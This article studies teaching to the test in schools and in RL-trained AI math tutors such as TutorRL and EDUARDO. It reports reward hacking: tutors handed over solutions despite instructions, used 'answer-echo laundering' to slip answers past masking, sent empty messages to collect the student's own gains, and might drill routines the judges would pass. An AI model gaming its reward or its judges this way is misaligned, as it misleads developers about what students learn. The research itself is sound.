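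The gap between white and black students was large on NAEP and grew slightly, but on the TAAS it shrank, and by 1998 it was about half the size of the NAEP gap. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority students may have spent more time on test preparation. They also note that some strong students had reached the top of the TAAS scale, which would artificially narrow the gap but also make the overall gains look smaller.

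Klein and colleagues also looked at about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texan schools who took three other tests a few weeks after the TAAS. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the other two, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average on TAAS mathematics gave almost no indication of its average on an open-ended mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.02. The schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from them.

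*RAND versus RAND*, a commentary from Education Next, contrasts this work with an earlier study from the same research organisation, in which Grissmer and colleagues found that Texas did better on NAEP than other states after they adjusted for students' backgrounds. The findings can both be true if Texas taught its students better than similar states did but its own test greatly overstated the improvement. Haney, in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, reports that between 1994 and 1997 the share of students who passed all the state's graduation tests rose by 20 percent, while the share who passed all parts of a college-readiness test fell from 65.2 to 43.3 percent. Changes in who took the college test could explain some of that fall.

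In 1996–97 Chicago began to require minimum scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills in grades three, six and eight. Students who fell short went to summer school, and those who failed again repeated the year. The city also put schools with very low reading scores on probation. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, followed individual students before and after the change. By 2000, scores were higher than earlier trends and the students' backgrounds would predict, by about 0.30 standard deviations in mathematics and about 0.20 in reading. Scores in comparable cities stayed roughly flat.

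Chicago students also took a state test with fewer consequences. Their scores on it were already rising before the policy and kept rising, without a jump like the one on the Iowa test. After adjusting for the earlier trend, Jacob estimated that the policy had a slightly negative effect on state test scores. The large Iowa gains did not carry over to the state test, but there was no collapse like the one on Test C, so students may not have lost much elsewhere.

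Chicago used the same version of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could compare results on identical questions. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills like calculation, and by 1.7 points on more complex skills like estimation and word problems. Calculation with fractions improved by 5.7 points, while word problems with several steps hardly improved. The Iowa test has more plain calculation than the state test, so reallocation would produce this pattern. The pattern also fits early studies that Lorrie Shepard, who worked on the 1991 study with Koretz, describes in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* in Issues in Science and Technology. In those studies, teachers whose students faced only tests of simple skills did not spend time on higher-order thinking.

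In reading, by contrast, students improved about equally on all types of question, but much more on the last fifth of the test (6.7 points) than on the first fifth (3.6 points). Jacob concludes that many students had kept concentrating to the end. Such a gain comes from students trying harder once the result mattered, rather than from drill or better understanding.

Teachers adapted in other ways too. Scores in science and social studies, which didn't count, rose only a quarter to half as much as scores in mathematics and reading. Schools also placed more students in special education, where their scores often didn't count, and held more children back before they reached a grade with a compulsory test.

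Reallocation requires teachers to know which topics will come up. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, examined how easily teachers could predict this in Massachusetts, New York and Texas. The tests left out some state standards (what students should learn in each grade) year after year, while a small number of others supplied a large share of the points. Students did better on questions about standards that had carried more points in earlier years. Teachers had probably concentrated on those standards, although test writers may also favour topics that teachers would have stressed anyway. In *The Testing Charade*, reviewed in Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools*, Koretz proposes a looser match between standards, lessons and tests, partly to make the tests harder to predict.

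### Two trials of teacher pay

Texas and Chicago changed many things at once and did not assign schools to the new policies at random. Two experiments in poorer countries did use random assignment. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) covered 100 primary schools in western Kenya, and *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) covered 300 rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Both programmes paid teachers extra for good test results. The Kenyan prizes ran for two years, and the researchers kept testing students afterwards. The Indian results cover two years of bonuses.

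| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools offered extra pay | 50 of 100 | 200 of 300 |
| How teachers earned it | Prizes for schools with the best or most improved scores | A bonus for each percentage point of improvement above 5 |
| Test that counted | The government's district exams | A test written for the trial |
| Teacher attendance | No change | No change |
| What teachers did more of | Exam preparation sessions | Extra classes, homework and practice tests |
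| Results on the test that counted | Higher | Higher by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language |
| Results elsewhere | No gain on a separate exam | Gains in science and social studies |

In Kenya, the gains were largely limited to the exams that earned the prizes. Students did no better on an exam the organisers gave in a different format, and the advantage did not last once the programme ended. Teachers mainly responded by holding more exam preparation sessions. They came to school no more often than before and set no more homework.

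Some questions on the Indian test followed the textbook format, such as 34 × 5. Others, which the researchers call conceptual, required the same knowledge in an unfamiliar form. In one, students had to find the missing number in 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 8 × □. A student who has only learned to carry out multiplication may not know what to do, while one who knows that multiplication is repeated addition can count the eights. Students in the bonus schools did better on both kinds of question.

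This result is weaker evidence of transfer than it may seem, because the conceptual questions were part of the test that earned the bonus, so teachers had a reason to prepare for them. It still shows that an incentive can raise scores on such questions when they count. The gains in science and social studies are better evidence that learning spread, since no teacher earned a bonus for them.

The tests are one likely reason for the difference. Kenyan teachers were preparing students for a familiar government exam, and old papers are an obvious guide to the next one. In Andhra Pradesh, a routine that covered the textbook questions would have left students unprepared for many of the others. In the coverage model's terms, drill had a higher c in Kenya than in India. Indian teachers also gave practice tests, but preparing students for a more varied test may have required covering more of the subject.

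Students' starting level may also matter. In schools where many children can barely read or calculate, better teaching of these basics should help in every subject, including those that carry no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's two kinds of teaching then support each other. The payment rules also differed. The Kenyan prizes went to schools that did well compared with others, while an Indian teacher or school earned something for every point beyond the threshold, regardless of how others did.

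Neither team varied the design of the test while keeping everything else the same, so comparing the two countries can't settle which of these explanations is right. But together the trials show that paying for test results does not always produce narrow drill, and that a real gain on the rewarded test does not guarantee a gain on other tests.

### Phelps's objections

Richard Phelps, an American writer on testing, thinks researchers have blamed the wrong cause. He starts from a scandal of the 1980s, when John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, noticed that his state's schools claimed to be above the national average despite their generally weak performance. Cannell found that every other state using the same kind of commercial test claimed this too. People called it the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town on American radio where all the children are above average. Phelps (2017),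 *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, points out that nearly all these tests had no formal consequences for students or teachers. School districts bought them, gave them without outside supervision and sometimes reused the same questions for years.

Phelps concludes that lax security inflates scores, whether or not the stakes are high. The SAT college admission test and professional licensing exams have very high stakes but tight security, and Phelps finds no sign of inflation in their scores. He adds that drilling students at length on test formats takes time from real teaching and tends to lower scores.

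His argument depends partly on what counts as high stakes. In Phelps (2010), *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, he complains that Koretz and his colleagues define the term so broadly that newspaper coverage is enough. He reserves it for consequences set by law or regulation, such as a lost job or a withheld diploma. The distinction matters for education policy, but it matters less for whether a rewarded score becomes misleading. Campbell's law applies whenever people use a number to make decisions, and a superintendent who wants good press has a motive to raise it.

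Poor test security alone can't explain the main findings. If teachers in the 1991 district had mainly taught leaked questions, their students should have done worse on the parallel form, which had different questions. They did about as well, although practice from the first test may have hidden a small loss. In Chicago, cheating by teachers increased after the policy began, but Jacob cites an estimate that it explains only an extremely small part of the gains. Even when test booklets are sealed, a teacher who has seen the previous five years of tests can predict which standards probably won't appear and leave them out.

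Phelps may still be right about format drill. The mathematics gains in Chicago were largest in calculation, which is part of the subject, so teachers could have produced them by changing what they taught, without spending any time on answer sheets. His examples of secure tests are less helpful. Most students take the SAT only a few times, and their teachers don't usually lose their jobs over the results, so it isn't closely comparable to a test that a school faces every year.

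He has a stronger point about secrecy. Koretz and his colleagues have never named the district or the tests, so nobody else can repeat or check their widely cited work. The later evidence from Texas and Chicago doesn't have this problem, because the tests are publicly known.

Outdated norms are another possible cause of the Lake Wobegon effect, and Phelps lists them among the causes Cannell suspected. A commercial test compares students with a norm group who took it when it was new. If students everywhere improve over the next seven years, most of them will score above the old average without any wrongdoing. This could explain a good part of what Cannell saw. It can't explain the four-month fall on Test C, because Koretz and colleagues used the same test and the same norms in both years. Before comparing Test C with Test B, they converted the Test C scores to norms set within a year of those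 for Test B. Jacob's comparison of identical questions in Chicago doesn't use norms at all.

Phelps's third objection is that low scores on the comparison tests may reflect boredom, and Phelps cites more than a dozen studies showing that students often make little effort on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues answer that low effort should affect NAEP about equally every year, so it would lower the scores without changing the trend. The parallel form in the 1991 study also had no consequences, and students did as well on it as on the official test.

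These replies don't answer one part of the objection. Students can also try harder on the rewarded test, as they apparently did in Chicago, and this widens the gap between the two tests even if nobody has taught more narrowly. Researchers can't attribute the whole gap to teaching to the test unless they also know where on the test, and on which questions, students improved.

### What happened in Atlanta

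Atlanta suggests that students can improve even while educators cheat on the tests used to judge their schools. In 2015 a court convicted eleven educators there of conspiring to change students' answers on state tests. The higher scores had brought them bonuses and national praise. Aldeman, in *Campbell's Law, Cheating, and Atlanta's NAEP Score Gains*, points out that the city's results on NAEP, which the educators could not easily manipulate, rose remarkably over the same period. In eighth-grade reading, Atlanta tied for the largest gain of any city, and in mathematics it had the largest.

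Cheating produces no learning, so it can't have caused the NAEP gains. The gains suggest that some of the seven responses occurred together, with useful teaching in some classrooms and altered answer sheets in others, or even both in the same school. The NAEP results don't show that pressure from the state tests improved teaching, because other policies or changes in the city's population could also have raised scores. We can't observe how Atlanta's scores would have changed without that pressure.

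The average gain was little comfort to parents, because NAEP gives no results for individual students or schools and so couldn't show whether their own child's score was real. A child whose answer sheet had been altered looked as if she needed no help. An independent test was still useful for judging a whole programme, because the official scores were worthless.

### From teachers to trained tutors

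Most of Koretz's seven responses have a counterpart in an AI tutor. Handing over the solution is close to cheating, and the sign-flipping trick is coaching. A tutor that spends its turns on the step most likely to appear in the follow-up problem is reallocating. A tutor can also explain better, and some of TutorRL's gain may have come from that. As in schools, no one can tell from the score alone how much each response contributed.

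An AI tutor is likely to find the responses that earn the most reward faster than a teacher would. TutorRL completed about 16,000 sessions in 48 hours. A teacher who gives five lessons a day would need almost 18 school years to give as many. She also never sees eight versions of the same lesson side by side, each with a score, so she may not notice that a trick works slightly better than an explanation.

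Teachers also have reasons to resist. Many want their students to understand fractions whether or not fractions are on the test, and colleagues would think badly of them if they read out the answers. The average bonus in the Indian trial was only about 3 percent of a teacher's yearly pay, and she had to weigh it against everything else that mattered to her. An AI tutor may start with good habits learned from human writing and from its instructions, but during training only the reward can protect those habits. For example, TutorRL trained without a penalty learned to give away most solutions, despite instructions not to.

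Some problems in schools have no real equivalent in AI tutoring. A tutor can't choose who takes the test, and a simulated student doesn't try harder to avoid repeating a grade, so the extra effort that complicated the Chicago results is probably less of a concern.

The greatest practical difference between schools and AI tutors is how easily the test can be changed. Koretz and his colleagues needed a district's permission to give their test, and another district withdrew a few weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences if its name came out. In the 1990s, NAEP tested a given subject only every few years. An AI tutor's developer can choose a different follow-up problem for every dialogue. If one kind of problem rewards a trick, the developer can replace it the same day and train the tutor again.

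New questions can still be predictable. Texas wrote a new test every year, but a teacher who had prepared students for the usual kinds of question still ran little risk of low scores. The same is true of a tutor if only the numbers in the follow-up problem change.

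## Testing the student on an unseen variant of the problem

Macina and colleagues change the follow-up problem for every dialogue. Their training recipe, EDUARDO, has the tutor and student work on one problem. The student then attempts a variant it hasn't seen, with the tutor's words hidden. Stating the original problem's answer helps much less, because the variant has a different answer. Whether the test also discourages drill depends on how far the variant departs from the original.

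The researchers trained four tutors this way, with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion weights. The student is the same frozen language model that TutorRL used. A typical run takes 10 to 12 hours and produces 25,600 dialogues, 16 for each problem drawn.

### How the problem pairs are made

The original problems are the 10,000 training and 500 test problems from TutorRL. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial model from Google, rewrote each one with new numbers, a new story or both. It was instructed to keep the solution structure and choose numbers that give a clean answer of the same kind, so a whole-number answer remains a whole number.

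The same model then solved each variant in a fresh session, without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept the variant only if the two answers matched, and let the model try again up to three times if they didn't. This check catches arithmetic slips, but a model that misreads a problem can misread it the same way twice. The check also doesn't test whether the variant has the same structure as the original. The researchers rely on the instructions for that.

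The researchers compared difficulty by having the student attempt each original and each variant 16 times. They rejected a variant if its solve rate was above 0.75 or differed from the original's by more than 0.375. This rule is loose because, for a training problem with the median solve rate of 0.25, it can only reject variants that are too easy.

The mean solve rates are close, at 28.9 percent for the originals and 28.0 percent for the variants. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.65, so individual pairs match only roughly. Some of that mismatch is measurement error, because a solve rate based on 16 attempts is imprecise.

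Almost 99 percent of the problems got a valid variant. For the rest, the test uses the original problem. The final dataset has 8,671 pairs, 8,238 for training and 433 for testing. It leaves out pairs in which the student never solved one of the problems or solved one in more than 90 percent of attempts.

An unseen variant can still share a lot with the original problem. In one published pair, the student works with the tutor on the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and then has to find the sum for 34,034. The first number is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 and the second is 2 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, so a student whose notes list the factors of the first already has four of the five factors of the second.

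### Hiding the tutor's words

After the last turn, the training program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages as they are. The student receives this transcript, learns that the conversation is over, and makes 16 attempts at the new problem. In TutorRL, by contrast, the student can still read everything the tutor wrote.

Macina and colleagues base this masking on research with human learners, who remember what they work out themselves far better than what they only read. The comparison is loose because the student here is a language model, with no memory for the dialogue to strengthen. For the test, the program removes the tutor's sentences from view, so only the student's own sentences can help it. Masking therefore makes it true by design that students learn more from their own words, rather than testing whether they do, and the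 tutor adapts to this.

During the test, the student can refer to what it wrote while being tutored. If the variant has the same structure, a complete worked solution to the tutored problem is probably the most useful thing to have, since the student can follow the same steps with new numbers. The tutor therefore has an incentive to get the student to write out its reasoning, but less incentive to make sure the student understands why the steps work.

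### From test results to a reward

EDUARDO measures the gain as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

The normalized gain, as education researchers call it, is the rise in the student's solve rate divided by the rise needed for a perfect score. If the solve rate rises from 0.25 to 0.50, the gain is 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. If the solve rate falls, the program uses the change in solve rate without dividing it.

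With 16 attempts, chance has a large effect on the measured gain. If the student's true chance of success after the dialogue is 0.50, it will typically solve between 6 and 10 of the 16, giving a gain between 0.17 and 0.50. The standard error of the solve rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125, and dividing by 0.75 gives a standard error of 0.17 for the gain. The starting solve rate also has an error, but the researchers measure that rate once and store it, so the error is the same for all 16 dialogues on a problem.

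Chance errors don't fully cancel out, because the formula enlarges gains but not losses. If the student solves a problem half the time, a tutor that changes nothing will still show an average gain of about 0.05.

The program then reduces any positive gain if the tutor uses too many words. Each turn has a budget of 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) for what the student sees and 512 for the tutor's private reasoning. Text that reaches twice its budget earns only half the credit. Longer turns carry more weight, so the tutor can't make up for a lecture by adding short filler turns.

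The dialogue must also pass two tests, which Macina and colleagues call gates. Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, judges the dialogue three times on each gate, and the majority verdict counts. A dialogue that fails either gate gets a reward of −0.2, however much the student improved.

- The handover gate fails a tutor that states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic. Putting the method into a question counts as naming it.
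- The correctness gate fails a tutor that makes a mathematical error, misjudges one of the student's steps, or leaves a student's mistake standing at the end. It would probably have caught the TutorRL tutor that accepted 81 as the answer to the calculator problem.

In the worked example, the dialogue earns 0.33, before any reduction for length, if it passes both gates and −0.2 if it fails either. TutorRL's developers had to balance their penalty against the extra marks that telling produced. With masking and a new problem, telling produces few extra marks, and Macina and colleagues could use the same setting for all four tutors.

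The gates still allow drill. A tutor may name a method once the student has made an attempt, and may demonstrate it on a different example. The judges for the correctness gate have instructions to ignore teaching style.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part does, Macina and colleagues trained the 4-billion-weight tutor three more times, each time leaving out either the gates, the masking or the near-transfer test. They then tested every version on 494 held-out problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge handover. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

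| Version of the tutor | Gain on the variant | Gain on the tutored problem | Solution handover (percent) | Win rate on MathDial (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | +0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) | +0.37 (0.33 to 0.42) | 31 | 78 |
| Without the gates | +0.23 (0.20 to 0.27) | +0.38 (0.34 to 0.43) | 61 | 65 |
| Without masking | +0.24 (0.20 to 0.27) | +0.39 (0.35 to 0.44) | 13 | 65 |
| Without near-transfer testing | +0.23 (0.19 to 0.27) | +0.40 (0.35 to 0.44) | 47 | 56 |
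| Before training | +0.10 (0.06 to 0.13) | +0.11 (0.08 to 0.15) | 17 | 30 |

The low handover rates for the untrained model and the version without masking are misleading, because many of their messages to the student were empty and so couldn't give anything away. The untrained model often used up its token allowance on private reasoning, which left 70 percent of its turns empty. The same problem left 27 percent of turns empty in the version without masking.

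The version without near-transfer testing is the most relevant to drill. Its reward came from the tutored problem, so if that kind of reward leads to drill, its students should do better on that problem and worse on the variant. Both results moved in that direction, from +0.37 to +0.40 on the tutored problem and from +0.25 to +0.23 on the variant, but the intervals overlap almost entirely. If the two variant results are independent, the true change on the variant could range from a loss of about 0.08 to a gain of about 0.04.

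The tutor's behaviour changed much more clearly. Handover rose from 31 to 47 percent, and the intervals don't overlap. This is probably because an answer in the student's notes is useful again when the test repeats the tutored problem. The handover gate was still in place during this training, but the tutor may have learned kinds of help that passed Qwen's check but not Gemini's, which is either stricter or just different.

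The experiment partly supports the worry about narrow tests. Tutors rewarded on the tutored problem gave away more solutions, but there was no measurable loss of transfer. The results don't settle whether tutors drilled their students, because no column in the table measures drill. A student who has learned only a routine can also solve the variant, so a tutor could switch from explaining ideas to drilling routines without lowering the transfer gain.

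The simulated student also limits what the experiment could have found. All four trained versions produced gains of 0.23 to 0.25 on the variant, and Macina and colleagues conclude that the student reaches its ceiling at about 0.24 whether it works out a solution or copies one. This can't be a fixed limit, since their largest tutor reached +0.29 with the same student. The untrained tutor also produced a gain of 0.10, although most of its messages were empty, so some of every tutor's gain probably comes from the student writing down its own attempts. That leaves only a narrow range in which an effect of drill could appear.

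A human student might respond differently. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones at the same points in real maths tutoring sessions. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1, given a prompt adapted from TutorRL's, made the same error about 2 percent of the time. Smaller models trained on real dialogues did so only 5 to 8 percent of the time. Macina and colleagues do not ask their simulated student to act confused, so its errors are genuine, but they are a language model's errors rather than a child's.

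Each version in the table was also trained only once, so the intervals cover variation from the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs. Another run without near-transfer testing might produce a handover rate nearer 40 percent, or nearer 55. Macina and colleagues accept this and claim only that the comparison identifies which behaviour each part affects.

### What the win rate measures

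Removing the near-transfer test from the full recipe had its largest effect on the win rate, which fell from 78 to 56 percent. The researchers measured the win rate on MathDial, a collection of dialogues in which real teachers tutor simulated students. They cut 500 of these dialogues off in the middle, had the tutor write the next message, and counted how often it beat the teacher's.

The scores come from *MathTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses a trained reward model, rather than human judges, to rate the teaching quality of single replies. *When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues) reports that the benchmark's developers trained this model to prefer replies that support the student over replies that give the answer away. A lower win rate therefore means that the model rated the tutor's replies as less supportive. It doesn't measure how much students learned from them.

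The win rate depends on more than handover, though. The tutor gave away more solutions without the gates than without near-transfer testing (61 percent compared with 47), yet it won more comparisons (65 percent compared with 56). The near-transfer test therefore seems to have improved something else about the replies as well. Removing the test had a smaller effect on a second collection, of real students' chats with tutors on the Eedi learning platform, where the win rate fell from 72 to 65 percent.

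A tutor can also do well on this kind of score even if its reward doesn't include an unseen problem. *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards success on the original problem and lets the student see the dialogue during the test. One checker blocks any message that contains the final answer, and another blocks messages that don't suit the simulated student's preferred way of learning. Training raised the tutor's average on four MathTutorBench tasks from 52.5 to 79.2 percent.

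Penalties had the opposite effect to the one in EDUARDO. When Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.25 for blocked messages, the average fell to 70.6 percent, and with 0.5 it fell to 66.0. This may be because a bad message in EDUARDO reaches the student and goes unpenalized unless a gate catches it, whereas in Sherpa it never reaches the student, so the tutor has already wasted a turn. Sherpa's penalty also applies when the tutor tries a teaching style the student dislikes, which the tutor can only discover by trying it.

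In Sherpa, student accuracy rose from 48.6 percent with the untrained tutor to 69.0 percent with the trained one, measured on the same problems the students were tutored on. The checker lets the tutor give partial solutions and every intermediate step, so some of these students may have had little to do but finish the calculation.

### The gap between the tutored problem and the variant

EDUARDO's developers measured both gains for tutors of many kinds, including some that had never trained on this reward.

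| Tutor | Gain on the tutored problem | Gain on the variant | Gap | Solution handover (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the model TutorRL started from | +0.18 | +0.14 | 0.04 | 93 |
| TutorRL | +0.22 | +0.13 | 0.09 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.41 | +0.21 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | +0.44 | +0.22 | 0.22 | 9 |
| EDUARDO, 27 billion weights | +0.46 | +0.29 | 0.17 | 9 |

A student who starts at the average solve rate of 0.28 has a solve rate of about 0.61 after the dialogue if the gain is 0.46, and about 0.49 if the gain is 0.29. In the school studies, a gap like this between a familiar test and a new one was a sign of score inflation. Here the gap can't result from training on a narrow reward, because it is just as large for Gemini and the untrained Qwen model.

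The student's notes may explain the gap more simply. A successful dialogue often ends with the student writing the correct answer. If the test repeats the problem, the student only has to copy that answer. The variant requires a new calculation, and small language models make calculation mistakes, so even a student who understood the method perfectly could score lower on it. The tutors that hand over most solutions have the smallest gaps, probably because the answer was in their own messages, which the program hides.

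The change in the gap during training is therefore more informative than its size. For the 27-billion-weight tutor, the gain on the tutored problem rose by 0.02 and the gain on the variant rose by 0.07, so the gap between them shrank from 0.22 to 0.17. Score inflation on the tutored problem would widen the gap. One would expect it to shrink when the reward depends on the variant, but the change isn't certain because each figure has an interval of about 0.04 on either side.

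If a tutor was trained on the tutored problem, the variant can serve as an audit item, which is a test item left out of the reward and used only to check whether the rewarded gains are real. TutorRL was trained this way. Its gain on the tutored problem was 0.22, up from 0.18 for the model it started from, while its gain on the variant was 0.13, down from 0.14. This is the pattern of score inflation, but the differences are within the margin of error.

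TutorRL's small gain on the tutored problem is more surprising. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' own tests, training increased the rise in the solve rate by 10 to 25 percentage points, depending on the penalty. A difference of 0.04 in normalized gain is only about 3 points for an average problem. Most of the advantage seems to disappear when students can't look back at what the tutor wrote. But the two studies also used different prompts and dialogue lengths, so masking may not explain the whole difference.

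Neither comparison can reveal score inflation on the variant. In EDUARDO, the variant is the rewarded test and the tutored problem is an even easier test, so checking for inflation would require a third problem that is less like the other two.

### Shortcuts and new habits

During development, tutors found ways to raise the reward that had little to do with teaching. In one, which Macina and colleagues call answer-echo laundering, the tutor told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it. The repeated words counted as the student's own, so the masking did not remove them. A bare answer doesn't help the student solve the variant, but a tutor that dictates a whole solution gives the student a worked example. The correctness gate now fails any tutor that asks the student to repeat what the tutor has just supplied.

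Other tutors sent messages with no real content and were rewarded for whatever gain the student made alone, so the gate also fails a tutor that never engages with the problem. The researchers read samples of the conversations as well and had a separate judge estimate how much of the work the student had done. These measures deal with shortcuts that somebody has noticed. Adak and colleagues warn that a simulated student that is easy to exploit can lead to a tutor being rewarded for the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

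The finished 27-billion-weight tutor also teaches differently from the model it started as. To compare them, Macina and colleagues used 100 moments from TutorMoments, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from real tutoring sessions. Each moment is a point where experienced teachers marked that the tutor had an important choice to make. The model takes over there and writes three messages to a simulated student, and a judge sorts its actions into 13 kinds of teaching move.

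| Teaching move | Before training (percent of moves) | After training (percent of moves) |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2 | 41.4 |
| Asking for an explanation or justification | 9.0 | 21.8 |
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Praise and checking in | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The gates penalise much of the tutor's explaining and answer-giving, so it isn't surprising that both became rare. The rise in requests for justification is more interesting, because no part of the reward explicitly covers them. In one example, the student must say which of two number sequences is arithmetic, one that grows by 2 each time or one that doubles. The trained tutor asks for the key difference between them, and the student explains it. The untrained model explains the difference itself and tells the student which option to select.

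Asking the student for reasons makes sense under this reward, because the student keeps its own explanations in its notes but would not keep the tutor's. This habit also counts against the simplest version of the drill hypothesis, in which the tutor only practises steps. But the tutor may not have found the habit entirely by itself. During training, it was told to let the student choose the method and that students remember best what they put into their own words.

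Guiding questions rose by 18 percentage points, compared with 13 for justification. Zhang and colleagues define guiding questions as leading questions or prompts for small steps that funnel the student towards a particular answer, without asking for independent justification. In another example, the trained tutor asks for the second term of a sequence, then for the rule, and then what to do with the second term to find the third. The student does all the calculations, but the tutor chooses every step. A tutor that used questions to drill a routine would look much the same.

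The share of moves in which the tutor steps back and lets the student work independently fell to zero. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help as a student improves, but the benefit usually appears over several problems. An EDUARDO dialogue covers one problem in a limited number of turns, so stepping back may do less to raise the score than another move would. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, who neglects whatever earns no bonus. The replays have only three tutor messages, which leaves little time to step back, but the untrained model sometimes did so under the same conditions.

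These comparisons are between the untrained model and the full recipe, so they don't show how much of the change is due to the near-transfer test and how much to the masking or the gates.

### A routine can still pass the test

Macina and colleagues gave their variants the same solution structure as the originals, so a routine that fits that structure will usually solve both. One example is the trick for quadratic roots, which comes from one of their pairs. In another pair, the student has to count the triangles that have whole-number sides, an even perimeter and two sides of given lengths. Those lengths are 5 and 2,008 in the tutored problem and 7 and 2,024 in the variant.

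The student needs to know that the third side of a triangle must be longer than the difference between the other two and shorter than their sum. For the first triangle, it must lie between 2,003 and 2,013. Because 5 and 2,008 add up to an odd number, the third side must also be odd to make the perimeter even. This leaves 2,005, 2,007, 2,009 and 2,011, so the answer is 4. The same reasoning gives 6 for the variant.

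Subtracting 1 from the shorter side is also a much quicker way to get both answers, and it works for every problem of this kind with an even perimeter. The tutor wouldn't have to state this rule. After the student made an attempt, the tutor could ask it to count the triangles when the shorter side is 3, then 4, then 5, and to describe the pattern in the answers 2, 3 and 4. The student would then write the rule in its own words, so the masking wouldn't remove it. Nothing the tutor said would be false, and the judges could reasonably decide that it hadn't given away the solution.

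A one-line rule is also easier to get into a student's notes than an argument about side lengths, and it leaves less room for mistakes on the test. In the coverage model, the routine covers the whole rewarded test, just as it did when the test repeated the tutored problem. The parallel form in the 1991 school study had the same weakness.

If the question asked for an odd perimeter instead, the third side could be 2,004, 2,006, 2,008, 2,010 or 2,012. A student who understood the first problem could find all five, while a student who knew only the rule would still write 4.

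## Choosing test problems that a drilled routine does not solve

As the triangles show, a test problem has to both be new to the student and change something the routine depends on.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, offered a way to describe such changes by dividing the distance between learning something and using it into several dimensions. The content dimensions are whether the person learned a fixed procedure or a general principle; whether success means more speed, more accuracy or a better approach; and whether the person only has to carry out a method or must also remember it and notice that it applies. The context dimensions are the subject, the place, the time since learning, the purpose, whether the person works alone, and the form of the task, such as speech or writing.

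A simulated student takes its test right after the dialogue, in typed text, with its own notes in view, so even an unusual problem stays close to the lesson in time and form. Where the test takes place and who else is present matter little for a language model. The test can still differ from the lesson in its subject, its purpose, and how much the student has to recognise for itself.

### A ladder of problems for one skill

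The tutored problem is again to count the triangles with sides of 5 and 2,008 and an even perimeter, and the rule is to subtract 1 from the shorter side. The table lists six test problems on the same skill, ordered roughly from most to least similar to the tutored problem.

| Change | Test problem | Correct answer | Student who knows only the rule | Writing and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The tutored problem again | 4 | solves it | No writing, a program scores it |
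| New numbers | Sides of 7 and 2,024 | 6 | solves it | A language model can rewrite it, a program scores it |
| Changed structure | Sides of 5 and 2,008, odd perimeter | 5 | writes 4 | The writer must know what the rule relies on, a program scores it |
| Choice of method | Sides of 6 and 8 with a right angle between them: how long is the third? | 10 | writes 5, or is stuck | Needs problems from several topics, a program scores it |
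| Explanation | Why can no triangle have sides of 3, 4 and 9? | The two short sides don't reach | is stuck | Easy to write, but a judge must score it |
| New context | Anna lives 5 km from school and Ben 9 km. How many whole-kilometre distances are possible between their homes? | 11 | writes 4 | Hard to write and check, a program scores it |

Changing the problem's structure is probably the best option for the effort. Such a problem takes little more work to write than one with new numbers, a program can still check the answer, and the tutor earns no reward for drilling the rule. It is hard to know which change to make. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can write it as a one-line program, run it on every candidate problem and keep the problems where it gives the wrong answer, though this only catches shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

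With a choice of method, the student has to notice which idea applies. Straight after a lesson on side lengths, that is normally obvious. If one test problem in four suits the rule, a student who uses it everywhere gets 25 percent. But the other three problems test things the tutor never taught, such as Pythagoras' theorem, so good and bad dialogues lead to similar results on them, and the reward carries less information about the teaching. It helps to choose problems that look alike and differ in method. (Mixed practice also affects how long students remember, which is a separate matter.)

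Explanations take a lot of compute to score. A typical EDUARDO run has 25,600 dialogues with 16 test attempts each, or 409,600 answers. A program can check that many numbers with almost no compute, but a language model would have to read every explanation. The two gates need about 154,000 judgements for the same run. The student can also memorise an explanation. If the tutor gets the student to write "the two short sides must reach" during the dialogue, the student can copy that sentence from its notes. Asking what is wrong with another student's solution makes copying harder.

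The problem about Anna and Ben shows why it is hard to write a problem with a new context. Their homes can be anything from 4 to 14 km apart, which gives 11 whole-number distances. A student who applies the triangle rule strictly leaves out 4 and 14, because a triangle can't be flat, and answers 9. But the homes and the school can lie on one straight line. The student understood the lesson but missed this case, so a wrong answer on a distant problem is weak evidence of drill.

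### When near and far results come apart

If students who did well on near problems also did well on far ones, developers could use only the near ones. In *SLATE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds after lessons written by language models. The lessons were slides rather than conversations, and nobody trained the models on the results, so the study is more about the tests than about tutors.

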